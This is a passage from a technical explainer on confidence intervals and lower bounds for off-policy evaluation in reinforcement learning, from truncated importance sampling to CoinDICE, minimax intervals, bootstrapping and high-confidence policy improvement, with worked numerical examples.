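That condition rules out trying many caps on the log and keeping the one with the highest bound, because that bound would be high partly by chance. Thomas and colleagues instead use one-twentieth of the trajectories to choose c. For each possible cap, they calculate the mean and variance of the capped returns and predict the bound that the remaining trajectories would give. They then compute the bound on the other nineteen-twentieths using the chosen cap. If the small part contains none of the rare large returns, the chosen cap may be poor, but the bound will still be valid, only looser. They describe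 the scheme as ad hoc and leave open how much data to set aside.

### An upper bound from the same log

Adding the margin to the capped average instead of subtracting it gives an upper bound on the mean of Y, but not on J(π). J(π) may be much higher than that mean because capping removed an unknown amount.

For example, suppose the behaviour policy takes an unusual route in 1 of every 1,000 trajectories, and the target policy would take it half the time. The unusual route always returns 1 and the ordinary one always returns 0.2, so the target policy's expected return is 0.6. The weight is 500 for the unusual route and about 0.5 for the ordinary one, which makes the weighted returns 500 and 0.1. With a cap of 10, the average settles at 0.11 as the log grows and the margin shrinks towards zero, so the analyst would eventually report an upper bound just over 0.11, well below the true value of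 0.6.

The correct method works with the shortfall, 1 − G, which measures how far each return is from the best possible one. The shortfall is also never negative, so the analyst can weight it, cap it and compute a lower bound on its mean in the usual way. If the average shortfall under the target policy is at least 0.39, the policy's value is at most 0.61. In general:

upper bound on J(π) = 1 − (lower bound on the mean of w(1 − G))

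Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the "mirroring trick" and trace its first use in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues.

In the example, the weighted shortfall is 0 on the unusual route and 0.4 on the ordinary one, so it has no long tail. For a log of 1,000 trajectories in which the unusual route appears once, with a cap of 1 and δ = 0.05 on each side, the upper bound is 0.61 and the lower bound is 0.09. The upper bound is almost exact, but the lower bound is nearly useless because the single success could have been a fluke. If the rare route led to failure and the ordinary one to a good return, the lower bound would be tight and the upper bound loose. One log can therefore be very informative for an optimistic planner but of little use to a cautious one. An interval written as "estimate plus or minus a margin" would hide this difference.

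Mirroring needs a known maximum return. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues point out in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) that an upper bound is much harder to obtain than a lower bound when a quantity is never negative but has no maximum. However large the sample, it may have missed a rare, enormous value. Such a value can't invalidate a lower bound, because it can only raise the mean.

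Both bounds also remain valid when the log lacks overlap. Thomas and colleagues show that if the target policy takes actions the behaviour policy never takes, the average weighted return underestimates the target policy's value, so a lower bound computed from it is still safe. In effect, trajectories that could not have been logged count as 0 in the lower bound and, by the same reasoning, as 1 in the mirrored upper bound. If 20% of the target policy's trajectories are of this kind, the two bounds stay at least 0.2 apart even with unlimited data.

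### The t-test and the bootstrap

The truncated bound holds for any distribution of weighted returns, so it is conservative for most of them. Two common statistical methods give tighter bounds but rely on an assumption that is only approximately true.

*Student's t-test* assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which becomes more accurate as the number of trajectories grows. The 95% lower bound is the average minus a multiple of its standard error, and for large samples that multiple is about 1.645. The *bootstrap* uses simulation instead of assuming normality. The analyst draws a new sample of n weighted returns from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and records its average. After the analyst does this 2,000 times, roughly the 5th percentile of the recorded averages serves as the 95% lower bound. BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap adjusts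 which percentile to use, based on how many of the simulated averages fall below the original average and on the skew of the data, estimated by leaving out each observation in turn.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared the t-test and BCa with the truncated bound. They drew samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computed a 95% lower bound on its mean. They repeated this 100,000 times and counted how often the bound was above the true mean, which should happen in at most 5% of cases. The truncated bound made no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while BCa's stayed close to 5% throughout. On this evidence, BCa gives the tightest bounds of the three at about the stated error rate. Thomas and colleagues add that medical researchers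 commonly use it.

They chose this gamma distribution because it resembles importance-weighted returns, but its tail is shorter than that of their own mountain-car data. A draw from the gamma distribution exceeds ten times the mean about once in 23 million draws. In the mountain-car sample of 100,000, the largest weighted return was more than 1,600 times the mean. The experiment therefore supports the two approximate methods for moderately skewed returns, but gives little evidence about the extreme cases for which they designed the truncated bound.

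In the unusual-route example, which is an extreme case, about 37% of logs with 1,000 trajectories don't contain the unusual route. Every weighted return is then 0.1 and the sample variance is zero, so the t-test's lower and upper bounds are both 0.1. The bootstrap bounds are also 0.1, because resampling identical numbers always produces the same average. The policy is worth 0.6, so the lower bound is correct but the upper bound is far too low.

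When the unusual route appears, both the average and the standard error jump. The t-test's lower bound exceeds 0.6 only if the route appears at least five times, which happens in about 0.4% of logs. With a nominal error rate of 5% on each side, the actual rates are therefore about 0.4% for the lower bound and 37% for the upper one. A long upper tail tends to make the t-test's lower bounds too conservative and its upper bounds too low. Mirroring removes most of the danger in this example. The t-test applied to the weighted shortfalls still misses when the unusual route is absent, but only by 0.0004.

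Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption of this kind. They note that even the strict bound assumes the environment will follow the same rules as when the log was collected. If visitors' tastes change from week to week, that assumption may cause more error than treating an average as normally distributed.

### Tighter intervals for one-step problems

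In many applications, such as the advertiser's, each trajectory has a single step. Researchers call this setting a *contextual bandit*. Each weight is then a single ratio instead of a long product, and several groups have used this simpler structure to build narrower intervals.

One approach treats each possible value of the policy as the odds in a gambling game. To test a candidate value v, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each record, the gambler bets a fraction λ of the money that the weighted reward will exceed v, so that the record multiplies the gambler's money by

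1 − λ + λXᵢ/v

If v is the true value, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the money reaches 20, the analyst can reject v as too low. The lower bound is the smallest v that the analyst does not reject. Since the weighted rewards are never negative, the gambler can never go into debt, so the argument holds even if the weights have no maximum.

The advertiser's ten records contain seven zeros, two weighted clicks of 0.25 and one of 4. With a bet of 0.1, fixed in advance, the gambler finishes with about 1.03 units for v = 0.30, which is no evidence against 0.30. For v = 0.03 the gambler finishes with just over 20 units, so the lower bound is about 0.03. This is a weak conclusion, but Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein could not exclude any value from these ten records.

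Waudby-Smith and colleagues found in simulations that 90% betting intervals were narrower than those from the 2015 truncated bound, as were intervals from a simpler formula they derived from the same idea. They present the comparison as context and do not claim that it is comprehensive. An earlier version of the method, in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), produced intervals not much wider than those from large-sample approximations, and their guarantee holds at every sample size. An analyst can also check a betting interval after each new record and stop whenever the result looks conclusive, which would invalidate the stated confidence level of an ordinary interval.

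Waudby-Smith and colleagues add two refinements. The first uses a reward model to remove predictable variation, as doubly robust estimation does. They limit the model's contribution when the weight is large, because the corrected rewards could otherwise become very negative and put the gambler in debt. Allowing a larger contribution made the interval narrower in large samples and wider in small ones.

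The second refinement bounds the difference between two policies directly. When one of them is the behaviour policy, each record contributes (w − 1)r. In the advertiser's log, each click on A counts as −0.75 and the click on B counts as +3, so the average is 0.15, the difference between 0.45 and 0.30. Bounding the difference directly is useful when the baseline's value is uncertain. Separate intervals for the two policies would each need a lower error probability, which makes the comparison less precise.

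Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro use another method, *empirical likelihood*, in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*. They consider every joint distribution of weights and rewards that could plausibly have produced the log and has an average weight of 1, as the real distribution always does. They find the one that makes the logged data most likely, and then all the others that make it nearly as likely. The lowest and highest policy values within this set are the bounds. A plausible distribution may include an extreme weight that the log does not contain, so the lower bound stays below 1 even if every logged reward is 1.

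They tested the method on 40 classification datasets, with 60 evaluations of each, and a stated confidence level of 95%.

| Interval | Coverage rate | Median width relative to empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Normal approximation | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| Binomial | 99.6% | 2.89 |

The binomial interval uses only the largest possible weight, and its guarantee holds at any sample size. The empirical likelihood interval was almost three times narrower, and its coverage still exceeded the stated level. But its guarantee is asymptotic, so coverage is certain to approach 95% only as the log grows without limit.

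Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) later observed this weakness in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, where they ran the method 100 times on a synthetic problem with 10,000 records. The lower bounds were very close to the true value on average, but they varied a lot, and when the permitted error probability was small, they exceeded the true value more often than that probability allowed. The behaviour and target policies made mistakes on different actions. Kuzborskij and colleagues measure such a mismatch by the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many records from the target policy itself would be equally informative. It was 655 for their 10,000 records and is about 3 for the advertiser's ten.

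Their own method starts from weighted importance sampling, which they call "self-normalized". Its estimate always stays between 0 and 1, but the bound has to allow for its bias. Their lower bound has the form

B × (estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) )

where the confidence level is 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, so a 95% bound has x ≈ 3.7. The margin ε reflects how much the estimate would change if a single record were replaced by another. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for bias and gets smaller as the two policies diverge. The last term allows for chance in which visitors or patients happened to arrive. To calculate ε and B, the analyst simulates the behaviour policy's choices for the logged states many times. This takes no knowledge of the rewards, but it does require the behaviour policy's exact probabilities.

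In the 100 repetitions, this bound was never above the true value. It was also tighter than the other bounds with a finite-sample guarantee when the permitted error was 10% or less, although none of them was close to the true value. The original proof contained a mistake, and the corrected theorem applies only when exactly one action in each state earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This condition holds in classification, where one label is correct, but not in advertising, where a visitor might click on either advert or on neither.

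The most recent direct comparison is by Ryu and colleagues. They developed a betting bound that averages over all possible fixed bets, so the analyst does not have to choose one. They proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound's distance from the true value shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the weighted rewards divided by √n. Earlier betting bounds were valid but had no comparable guarantee.

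They tested the betting bound by using lower bounds to choose among 48 candidate policies, on three datasets of a million records each and on samples of 1% and 10% of them. They compared it with the empirical Bernstein bound and *logarithmic smoothing*, which uses a logarithm to compress large weighted rewards. Over 50 repetitions, the betting bound was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in all nine combinations of dataset and sample size. It helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of one dataset, the policy selected using the betting bound improved on the unregularised baseline by 44%, compared with 41% for empirical Bernstein and 35% for logarithmic smoothing. With the full dataset, the improvements were 4.0%, 3.8% and 3.0%, respectively.

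Ryu and colleagues scored the policies that each bound selected but did not report coverage rates or interval widths, so their results do not show which interval is narrowest. Most of these methods evaluate one policy at a time, although estimates for different policies from the same log are correlated. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) combines empirical likelihood with a prior belief to analyse several policies jointly, so it can quantify the uncertainty in the difference between any two of them.

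## How can bounds stay useful over long horizons?

The narrow intervals for one-step problems do not carry over to long trajectories, because every extra step multiplies another ratio into the weight. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the target policy takes the first action 90% of the time. Each step then contributes a ratio of 1.8 or 0.2. The average ratio is 1, but the average squared ratio is

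0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64

If these probabilities are the same in every state, then the ratios at different steps are independent and the mean squared weight of a T-step trajectory is 1.64ᵀ. The effective sample size is roughly the number of logged trajectories divided by this figure.

| Steps | Mean squared weight | Logged trajectories needed to match 100 from the target policy |
|---|---|---|
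| 1 | 1.64 | 164 |
| 10 | 141 | 14,100 |
| 20 | 19,800 | about 2 million |
| 100 | 3 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²³ |

The mean weight is 1 at every length, but almost all of it comes from trajectories that the log is very unlikely to contain. Over 100 steps, the target policy takes the first action about 90 times. The behaviour policy takes it 90 times or more in about 1.5 of every 10¹⁷ trajectories. A typical logged trajectory, with 50 of each action, has a weight of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. For a log of such trajectories, the truncated lower bound would still be valid but close to the worst possible return.

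A partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, since later actions cannot affect it. This helps with early rewards, but the weights on later ones still grow. In this example, discounting shrinks later rewards faster than their weights grow only if γ is below about 0.78, and a reward ten steps away then counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one.

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, note that the variance of any unbiased estimator grows exponentially with the horizon, so a better unbiased estimator cannot solve the problem. The methods that work over long horizons allow some bias and make stronger assumptions about the environment.

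### Weighting visits instead of trajectories

Trajectory weights treat every history as unique, which is often unnecessary. If the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next, only how often each policy reaches that state matters, not the path it took. Liu and colleagues built an estimator on this idea in 2018.

Let d^π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps discounted and the shares adding up to 1. The value is then an average over single logged steps:

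(1−γ) J(π) = E[ (d^π(s) / d^b(s)) × (π(a|s) / b(a|s)) × r ]

The first ratio corrects for how often the two policies visit the state, and the second for how often they take the action there. The factor 1−γ converts a total return into an average reward per step.

Suppose that in the example above, the first action always leads to state X and the second to state Y. After the first step, the behaviour policy spends half its time in each state, while the target policy spends 90% in X. The visit ratios are therefore 1.8 for X and 0.2 for Y. A record's weight is the product of two ratios, so whether the horizon is 20 steps or 20,000, the weight cannot exceed 3.24 and its mean square is about 2.69.

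The difficulty is that the log shows how often the behaviour policy visited each state, but not how often the target policy would. Wang and colleagues obtain the visit ratio w(s) from a balance equation, which holds for every state s′:

w(s′) d^b(s′) = (1−γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σ d^b(s, a, s′) × (π(a|s) / b(a|s)) × w(s)

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states, and the sum runs over all states and actions that can lead to s′. The left side is the target policy's share of visits to s′. The right side counts the trajectories that start there and those that arrive from elsewhere. The analyst can estimate everything except w from the log, so a problem with ten states gives ten equations with ten unknowns.

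A robot with continuous sensor readings has no such finite list of states, so the analyst has to fit a function, often a neural network, for the visit ratio, the Q-function or both. An interval then has to allow for both *sampling error*, which comes from having a limited log, and *model error*, which is the bias of a fitted function that cannot represent the true one. Most published intervals allow for only one of the two.

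### CoinDICE: reweighting the records

Dai and colleagues extended empirical likelihood, one of the methods for one-step problems, to visit-based weights. Their method, CoinDICE, uses a sample of starting states and a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

Ordinarily each of the n records counts equally, with a share of 1/n. CoinDICE also considers other ways of dividing the shares, provided that they stay within a small *divergence*, or statistical distance, of the equal division. With one common choice of divergence, the shares pᵢ must satisfy

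Σᵢ (npᵢ − 1)² ≤ ξ

For each permitted division, the method finds visit ratios that satisfy the balance equations in the reweighted data and computes the resulting value. The bounds are the lowest and highest of these values.

For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. With 10,000 records, a typical share can then change by about 2%. If the value were a plain average, the bounds would match the standard interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Dai and colleagues proved that one degree of freedom is enough even with many balance equations, where existing theory would have required many more. With 100 degrees of freedom, for example, ξ would be about 124 and the interval almost six times as wide.

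Each bound is the solution of one optimisation problem, so solving two such problems gives the interval without trying every division of the shares. A bootstrap, by contrast, repeats the estimation for every resampled dataset.

The guarantee assumes that transitions are independent, or come from a process in which the starting state's influence fades quickly. It also assumes that the chosen features can represent the target policy's Q-function. If they can't, the value estimate may be off by up to twice the features' smallest possible error in approximating that function, and the interval does not account for this error. The coverage is exact only as the log's size approaches infinity. Dai and colleagues also derived a finite-sample version, but found that it could be conservative and used the large-sample version in their experiments.

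CoinDICE was compared with intervals built from step-wise importance sampling, using the empirical Bernstein inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap. The tests included FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ground, and Taxi, which has 2,000 states. Trajectories had 100 steps in FrozenLake and 500 in Taxi. In FrozenLake, the target policy had a value of 0.74 and the behaviour policy 0.24. Across 200 random datasets for each setting, CoinDICE had narrower intervals than the other methods, and its coverage rates were closer to the stated confidence levels. The importance-sampling intervals lost more accuracy here than in a one-step test, as the growth of the weights would suggest.

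The evidence is weaker for Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where CoinDICE used neural networks and 25 trajectories of 100 steps. To leave out model error, Dai and colleagues checked whether each interval contained the median estimate of a large ensemble of networks rather than the policy's true value, so an error common to all the networks would not have counted as a miss. CoinDICE again did better than importance sampling, but its coverage still suffered, probably because the optimisation stopped short of the best solution.

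### A worst case for every state

Transitions in a real log are not independent, because they follow one another. Wang and colleagues handle this by considering one state at a time. Whenever the process is in state s, the same probabilities govern the next action and the next state, so the recorded visits to s provide independent draws of an action and its outcome, even if the whole log is a single trajectory.

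Their method builds a *Wasserstein ball* for each state, which contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the distribution of observed draws. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Moving 1% of the probability to an outcome 0.5 units away takes 0.005 units of work. Distributions in the ball can include outcomes that never occurred in the log, whereas CoinDICE can only reweight recorded ones.

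The lower bound comes from *robust value iteration*, which starts with a guess v(s) for the value of every state and repeats two operations:

1. For each state, find the distribution in its ball that gives the lowest expected value for the next state, after correcting for the two policies' action probabilities.
2. Replace v(s) with the target policy's expected immediate reward plus γ times that lowest value.

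When the numbers stop changing, their average over the starting states gives the lower bound, apart from a small correction that shrinks quickly with more data. For the upper bound, the method uses the highest expected value instead of the lowest.

The horizon still matters, but much less than with products of ratios. The number of visits to each state required by the theory grows roughly with (γ/(1−γ))². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the effective horizon ten times longer and multiplies the required visits by about 120.

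The radius of each ball and the width of the interval shrink in proportion to 1/√nₛ, where nₛ is the number of visits to the state. No method can improve on this rate when there are few states. But if a log of n steps is spread evenly over many states, the interval is wider by a factor of about the square root of the number of states, which is about 3 for ten states and 45 for the 2,000 states of Taxi. The method is conservative because it uses the worst case in every state at once, although a lucky sample in one state would often offset an unlucky one in another. Wang and colleagues accept this because allowing for such offsets would generally make the bounds too hard to compute.

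They tested the intervals on two small problems, with a discount factor of 0.95. One is about when to repair a deteriorating machine and has ten states, and the other is about drug doses for patients and has six. With enough data, the error rate of the 95% intervals stayed within about 5% over 200 trials. In the machine problem, though, it was too high with 200 or fewer trajectories of 300 steps, or up to 60,000 logged steps. So besides being wide in large problems, the method's intervals can be unreliable in small ones.

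In 2020, Feng and colleagues proposed the *kernel Bellman* interval, which searches over Q-functions instead of environments. It keeps every Q-function that is sufficiently consistent with the log and uses the lowest and highest values among them as its bounds. The interval holds for finite samples but assumes independent transitions. Wang and colleagues point out that its width shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for an interval that shrinks with the square root.

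### An interval for model error

CoinDICE treats model error as negligible, and the Wasserstein method avoids it by keeping a separate value for every state. Jiang and Huang did the opposite. They ignored sampling error in their theory and built an interval that measures model error. It rests on a single expression:

L(w, q) = q(s₀, π) + E[ w(s, a) × (r + γq(s′, π) − q(s, a)) ]

Here w is a candidate for the visit ratio of state-action pairs, scaled to match total returns, and q is a candidate for the Q-function. The term q(s₀, π) is q's predicted value at the starting state when π chooses the action. The inner brackets contain the difference between q's prediction at one step and the sum of the reward received and q's prediction at the next step.

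L equals J(π) if either q is the true Q-function or w is the true visit ratio, even if the other is wrong. If q is correct, these disagreements average to zero for every state and action, so errors in w don't matter. If w is correct, the weighted disagreements add up along the target policy's path and exactly correct the error in q's starting prediction. With one-step trajectories, L is the doubly robust formula.

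An analyst does not know either function, but may be willing to assume that the true Q-function belongs to some class, such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. For any fixed w, J(π) must then lie between the lowest and the highest values of L over that class. Every w gives a valid interval, so the analyst can search a second class, of possible visit ratios, for the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound:

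upper bound = min over w of (max over q of L(w, q))

lower bound = max over w of (min over q of L(w, q))

In the advertiser's problem, the true click rates are 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, and the new policy is worth 0.45. Suppose the analyst knows only that A's click rate is between 0.2 and 0.3 and B's is between 0.4 and 0.6, and incorrectly gives every record a weight of 1. L then simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6 × (q(B) − q(A)), which ranges from 0.36 to 0.54. This interval contains 0.45, and its width comes from the incorrect weights. With the correct weights of 0.25 for A and 4 for B, L is exactly 0.45 for every q in the class.

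An analyst who instead trusts the class of visit ratios can swap the roles of w and q. Suppose the Q-function class contains only the crude model that predicts 0.30 for both adverts, while the weights may lie between 0.2 and 0.3 for A and between 3.5 and 4.5 for B. L now ranges from 0.428 to 0.472, and this interval again contains the true value.

Jiang and Huang found that when both classes are convex, containing every average of their members, these two intervals have the same endpoints in reverse order. The analyst can compute both endpoints and use the smaller as the lower bound without knowing which class is right. The interval is valid if either class contains the true function, and it shrinks to a point if both do. If one of the classes is known to be right, the analyst can tell from the order of the endpoints which one is wrong.

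If both classes are wrong, the interval may be narrow and still miss the true value. With the crude model and a weight of 1 for every record, L is 0.30, and the interval is just that number. Jiang and Huang warn that nobody can verify from the data that at least one class is right.

They tested the method on CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, using neural networks for both classes. When they enlarged the Q-function network, the endpoints changed places, as the theory predicts. With logs of 30 to 150 trajectories, their interval was much narrower than one derived from an earlier method, but with small logs it often missed the true value because it did not account for sampling error.

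To add that allowance, Jiang and Huang resampled each log 20 times with replacement, computed an interval for each resample, and kept the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound. The intervals then contained the true value in every run and were only moderately wider, especially for larger logs. But there were only ten runs at each log size, and a method with 75% true coverage would have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten. The width comparison also favours their method, as they acknowledge, because they set a high limit on the weights to keep the optimisation stable, which directly widens the older interval.

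The optimisation was also unstable. To stabilise it, the method lets a record's weight depend on the reward and next state that followed, although a true visit ratio depends only on the state and action. In a test on Taxi, this made the bounds looser, even with plenty of data. The interval can also be used to choose a policy, which belongs with the discussion of exploration.

### Refitting the model many times

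Another way to get an interval is to keep using a fitted model or Q-function and bootstrap the whole estimation procedure. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, resample the logged transitions with replacement, refit the model or Q-function, and recompute the target policy's value. Repeating this many times shows how much estimates from resampled logs differ from the original estimate. Building an interval from these differences requires assuming that the original estimate differs from the true value in the same way. The method can work with a biased estimate, as long as the bias disappears in large samples.

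Kostrikov and Nachum proved that the coverage rate approaches the stated level as the log grows, but only under a strong form of overlap. Every state and action that the target policy would reach must have at least some fixed minimum probability of appearing in the data. An upper limit on the visit ratios isn't enough, because an action with no records takes its predicted outcome from a default assumption, and a single record replaces that default completely. A tiny change in the data can therefore make the estimate jump, whereas a bootstrap relies on small changes having small effects. The condition almost never holds in problems with continuous states or actions.

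Kostrikov and Nachum suggest two remedies. The first, *regularisation*, pulls the fitted model towards a default, and the pull weakens gradually as records accumulate, which removes the jumps. Regularisation also introduces some bias, because the interval is then correct for the regularised value and not for J(π) itself. The second remedy is for small logs, where a bootstrap tends to understate the uncertainty. It adds two copies of each record, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower one. In their experiments, they changed the reward by a quarter of its standard deviation. This raises the overall variance of the rewards by only about 4%, but it creates some variation where the few available records all had the same reward.

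In FrozenLake, over 200 datasets, the plain bootstrap's coverage was close to the stated level for large logs but far too low for logs with fewer than 50 episodes. With the altered rewards, coverage was close to the stated level in small logs too, and usually slightly above it. Most of the intervals based on importance sampling were far too narrow or far too wide.

The results for continuous control were more mixed. Kostrikov and Nachum used Reacher and two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with five random seeds for each method. Fitted Q-functions gave better intervals than fitted models, and both were much better than importance sampling. Without regularisation, some of the Q-function intervals were so far off that they did not fit on the chart. With regularisation, some of the HalfCheetah intervals missed the true value, apparently because regularisation adds bias. Five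 seeds are too few to estimate a coverage rate.

Later work questioned resampling single transitions, because it ignores the dependence between steps of the same trajectory. Hao and colleagues (2021) resampled complete episodes and refitted the Q-function each time. Shi and colleagues (2021) instead corrected the bias of the fitted Q-function before applying a normal approximation. Their *deeply debiased* interval requires a smooth Q-function and a large log.

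A log may contain only fragments of episodes. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a bootstrap that can use them. The method pools all the records to estimate the probability of each next state, separately for each step. It then runs the behaviour policy in this estimated environment to generate a new log of the same size, and evaluates the target policy from that log. Repeating this gives the spread of the estimates. A simulated trajectory can join transitions from different logged trajectories, so it may follow a path that no single logged trajectory contains.

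Their formula for the large-sample variance shows why long horizons are manageable here:

variance × n ≈ Σₜ E[ (visit ratio at step t)² × (variance of the outcome at step t) ]

Here the visit ratio covers the state and the action together, and the outcome is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The squared ratios add up over the steps instead of multiplying. In the example with two actions and 100 steps, if the outcome is equally variable everywhere, about 270 logged trajectories are as informative as 100 from the target policy. Weighting whole trajectories would require 3 × 10²³ logged trajectories.

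This formula applies to large logs, and the experiments show what can happen with smaller ones. In the Cliff-walking test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for each move and 50 for a fall. Wang, Li and colleagues repeated each off-policy evaluation 100 times. The table gives the coverage rate of the 95% intervals, followed by their average width.

| Logged trajectories | Resampling episodes | Resampling transitions | Model-based bootstrap |
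|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, 944 | 99%, 2,370 | 72%, 687 |
| 100 | 99%, 67 | 100%, 264 | 86%, 96 |
| 200 | 94%, 5.6 | 90%, 5.5 | 88%, 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 | 95%, 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, 2.5 | 95%, 2.5 | 94%, 2.5 |

Wang, Li and colleagues call the model-based bootstrap clearly more efficient in this test because its intervals are shorter, though they note that its coverage can be too low in small samples. At the 95% level, the table gives little support for the efficiency claim. With 50 trajectories, the intervals are shorter but miss the true value in 28% of cases. With 100, they are wider than the intervals from resampling episodes and still cover the true value less often. From 500 trajectories on, the three methods are practically the same.

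A second test supports the method better. In a two-state problem whose transition probabilities change over time, the model-based bootstrap had 93% coverage and an average width of 1.36 with 100 logged trajectories. Resampling episodes gave 92% and 1.53. But these trajectories had only ten steps, so the experiment doesn't test long horizons. Both problems also have a small, finite set of states, as the theory requires.

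### Adding synthetic trajectories

If a log contains few trajectories like those of the target policy, an analyst can train a generative model on the log and use it to produce more. Some models predict one step at a time, while others generate an entire trajectory at once, including *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods have improved estimates in some areas, including robot control, but lack rigorous measures of uncertainty in multi-step problems. They provide only a point estimate, and generating a million trajectories would make it a very precise estimate of the policy's value in the synthetic environment without measuring how much that environment differs from the real one.

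PERRY measures this gap using the real trajectories. It offers one method for a particular starting state and another for the average over all starting states. The first, CP-Gen, would suit a clinician asking how a treatment policy would work for patients at a certain stage of a disease. It trains the generative model on half of the log. For the real trajectories in the other half, it generates synthetic ones with the same starting state and records the differences in return. Importance weights adjust these differences for the change from the behaviour policy to the target policy. If the middle 95% of the weighted differences run from −0.25 to 0.10, and the synthetic trajectories for a given starting state have an average return of 0.70, the interval is 0.45 to 0.80.

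This technique is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses past prediction errors to set a range for the next one, without assuming a particular distribution. That makes it robust, but it also means the range reflects the spread of individual returns, which does not shrink as the log grows. A range that contains most individual differences also may not contain their average. If 2% of the differences are −100 and the rest are zero, the middle 95% are all zero, but the average is −2.

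The second method, DR-PPI, aims directly at the average. It builds on *prediction-powered inference*, which combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements:

estimate = average prediction + average of (real outcome − prediction)

The first average can use as many synthetic trajectories as the analyst likes, so it adds almost no sampling error. The second uses real data to correct the generative model's bias. If the synthetic trajectories average 0.70 and the model overestimates by an average of 0.08 on the real data, the estimate is 0.62. The width of the interval then depends mainly on how much the corrections vary. A poor generative model makes them larger and less consistent, which widens the interval.

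Mandyam and colleagues tested both methods on simulated inventory control, robot control and sepsis treatment, and on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. The intervals consistently contained the reference values and were as narrow as or narrower than those from valid methods that use only real data. Long horizons are still difficult with synthetic data. The real trajectories come from the behaviour policy, and PERRY reweights their returns by the full product of action ratios. Over 100 steps with the two policies from the first example, the correction would again depend on trajectories that the log almost certainly does not contain.

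## How does a lower bound make it safer to try a new policy?

With a lower bound, an organisation can choose to run a new policy only if the bound is at least as high as the performance it requires. But the organisation usually finds that policy by searching the same log it then uses to compute the bound. As the example of 100 equally good policies showed, the policy that scores best in such a search looks better than it is, and an ordinary 95% bound does not correct for this.

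Thomas and colleagues solved this problem in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* by separating the search for a policy from the test of it. The user sets the required performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns either a policy or "no solution found". The probability that it returns a policy that performs below the requirement is at most δ.

### One candidate and one test

The algorithm has four steps:

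1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to find a single candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the requirement. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Any learning method could do the search, but Thomas and colleagues designed one that predicts which policies will pass the test. It estimates each candidate policy's value by weighted importance sampling and predicts the lower bound that the test set would give. It then selects the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none are. In the earlier two-policy example, with the baseline's value as the requirement, the search would select A, because B would probably fail.

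When there are few trajectories, the search tends to find a policy that does extremely well on the search set and then fails the test. To limit this, the algorithm can mix each new policy with the current one:

mixed policy = α × new policy + (1 − α) × current policy

If the current policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly searching with part of the search set and checking the result on the rest. A poor search can miss a better policy, but it does not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the test.

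The guarantee holds only if the algorithm tests a single candidate. Suppose the search produced two candidates, both slightly worse than required, and the algorithm tested both on the same data and returned one that passed. Each could have a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 10%. With 20 such candidates, the chance would be 64% if the tests were independent, and it could reach 100% in the worst case.

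The alternative mentioned earlier, testing every candidate on the whole log and dividing the permitted error among them, requires a wider margin than searching on a fifth of the log and testing one candidate on the rest. Under normal errors, a single 95% bound computed on the whole log has a margin of 1.645 standard errors. Reserving a fifth of the log for the search raises that margin to 1.84 of the same standard errors. Testing just two candidates on the whole log already requires 1.96, and the margin keeps growing with the number of candidates. The main drawback of the single test is that the search can use only a fifth of the data.

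The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the algorithm will ever return a policy, since an algorithm that always answered "no solution found" would satisfy it. It doesn't limit the share of returned policies that are bad, either. Suppose 100 organisations run the algorithm with δ = 0.05. In 90 of them the candidate is just below the requirement, and in the other 10 it is above the requirement and has a 50% chance of passing. On average, up to 4.5 bad policies and 5 good ones would pass, so nearly half of the returned policies could be bad. The bad ones would be only slightly below the requirement, however, because a candidate far below it seldom passes.

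### Improving a policy repeatedly

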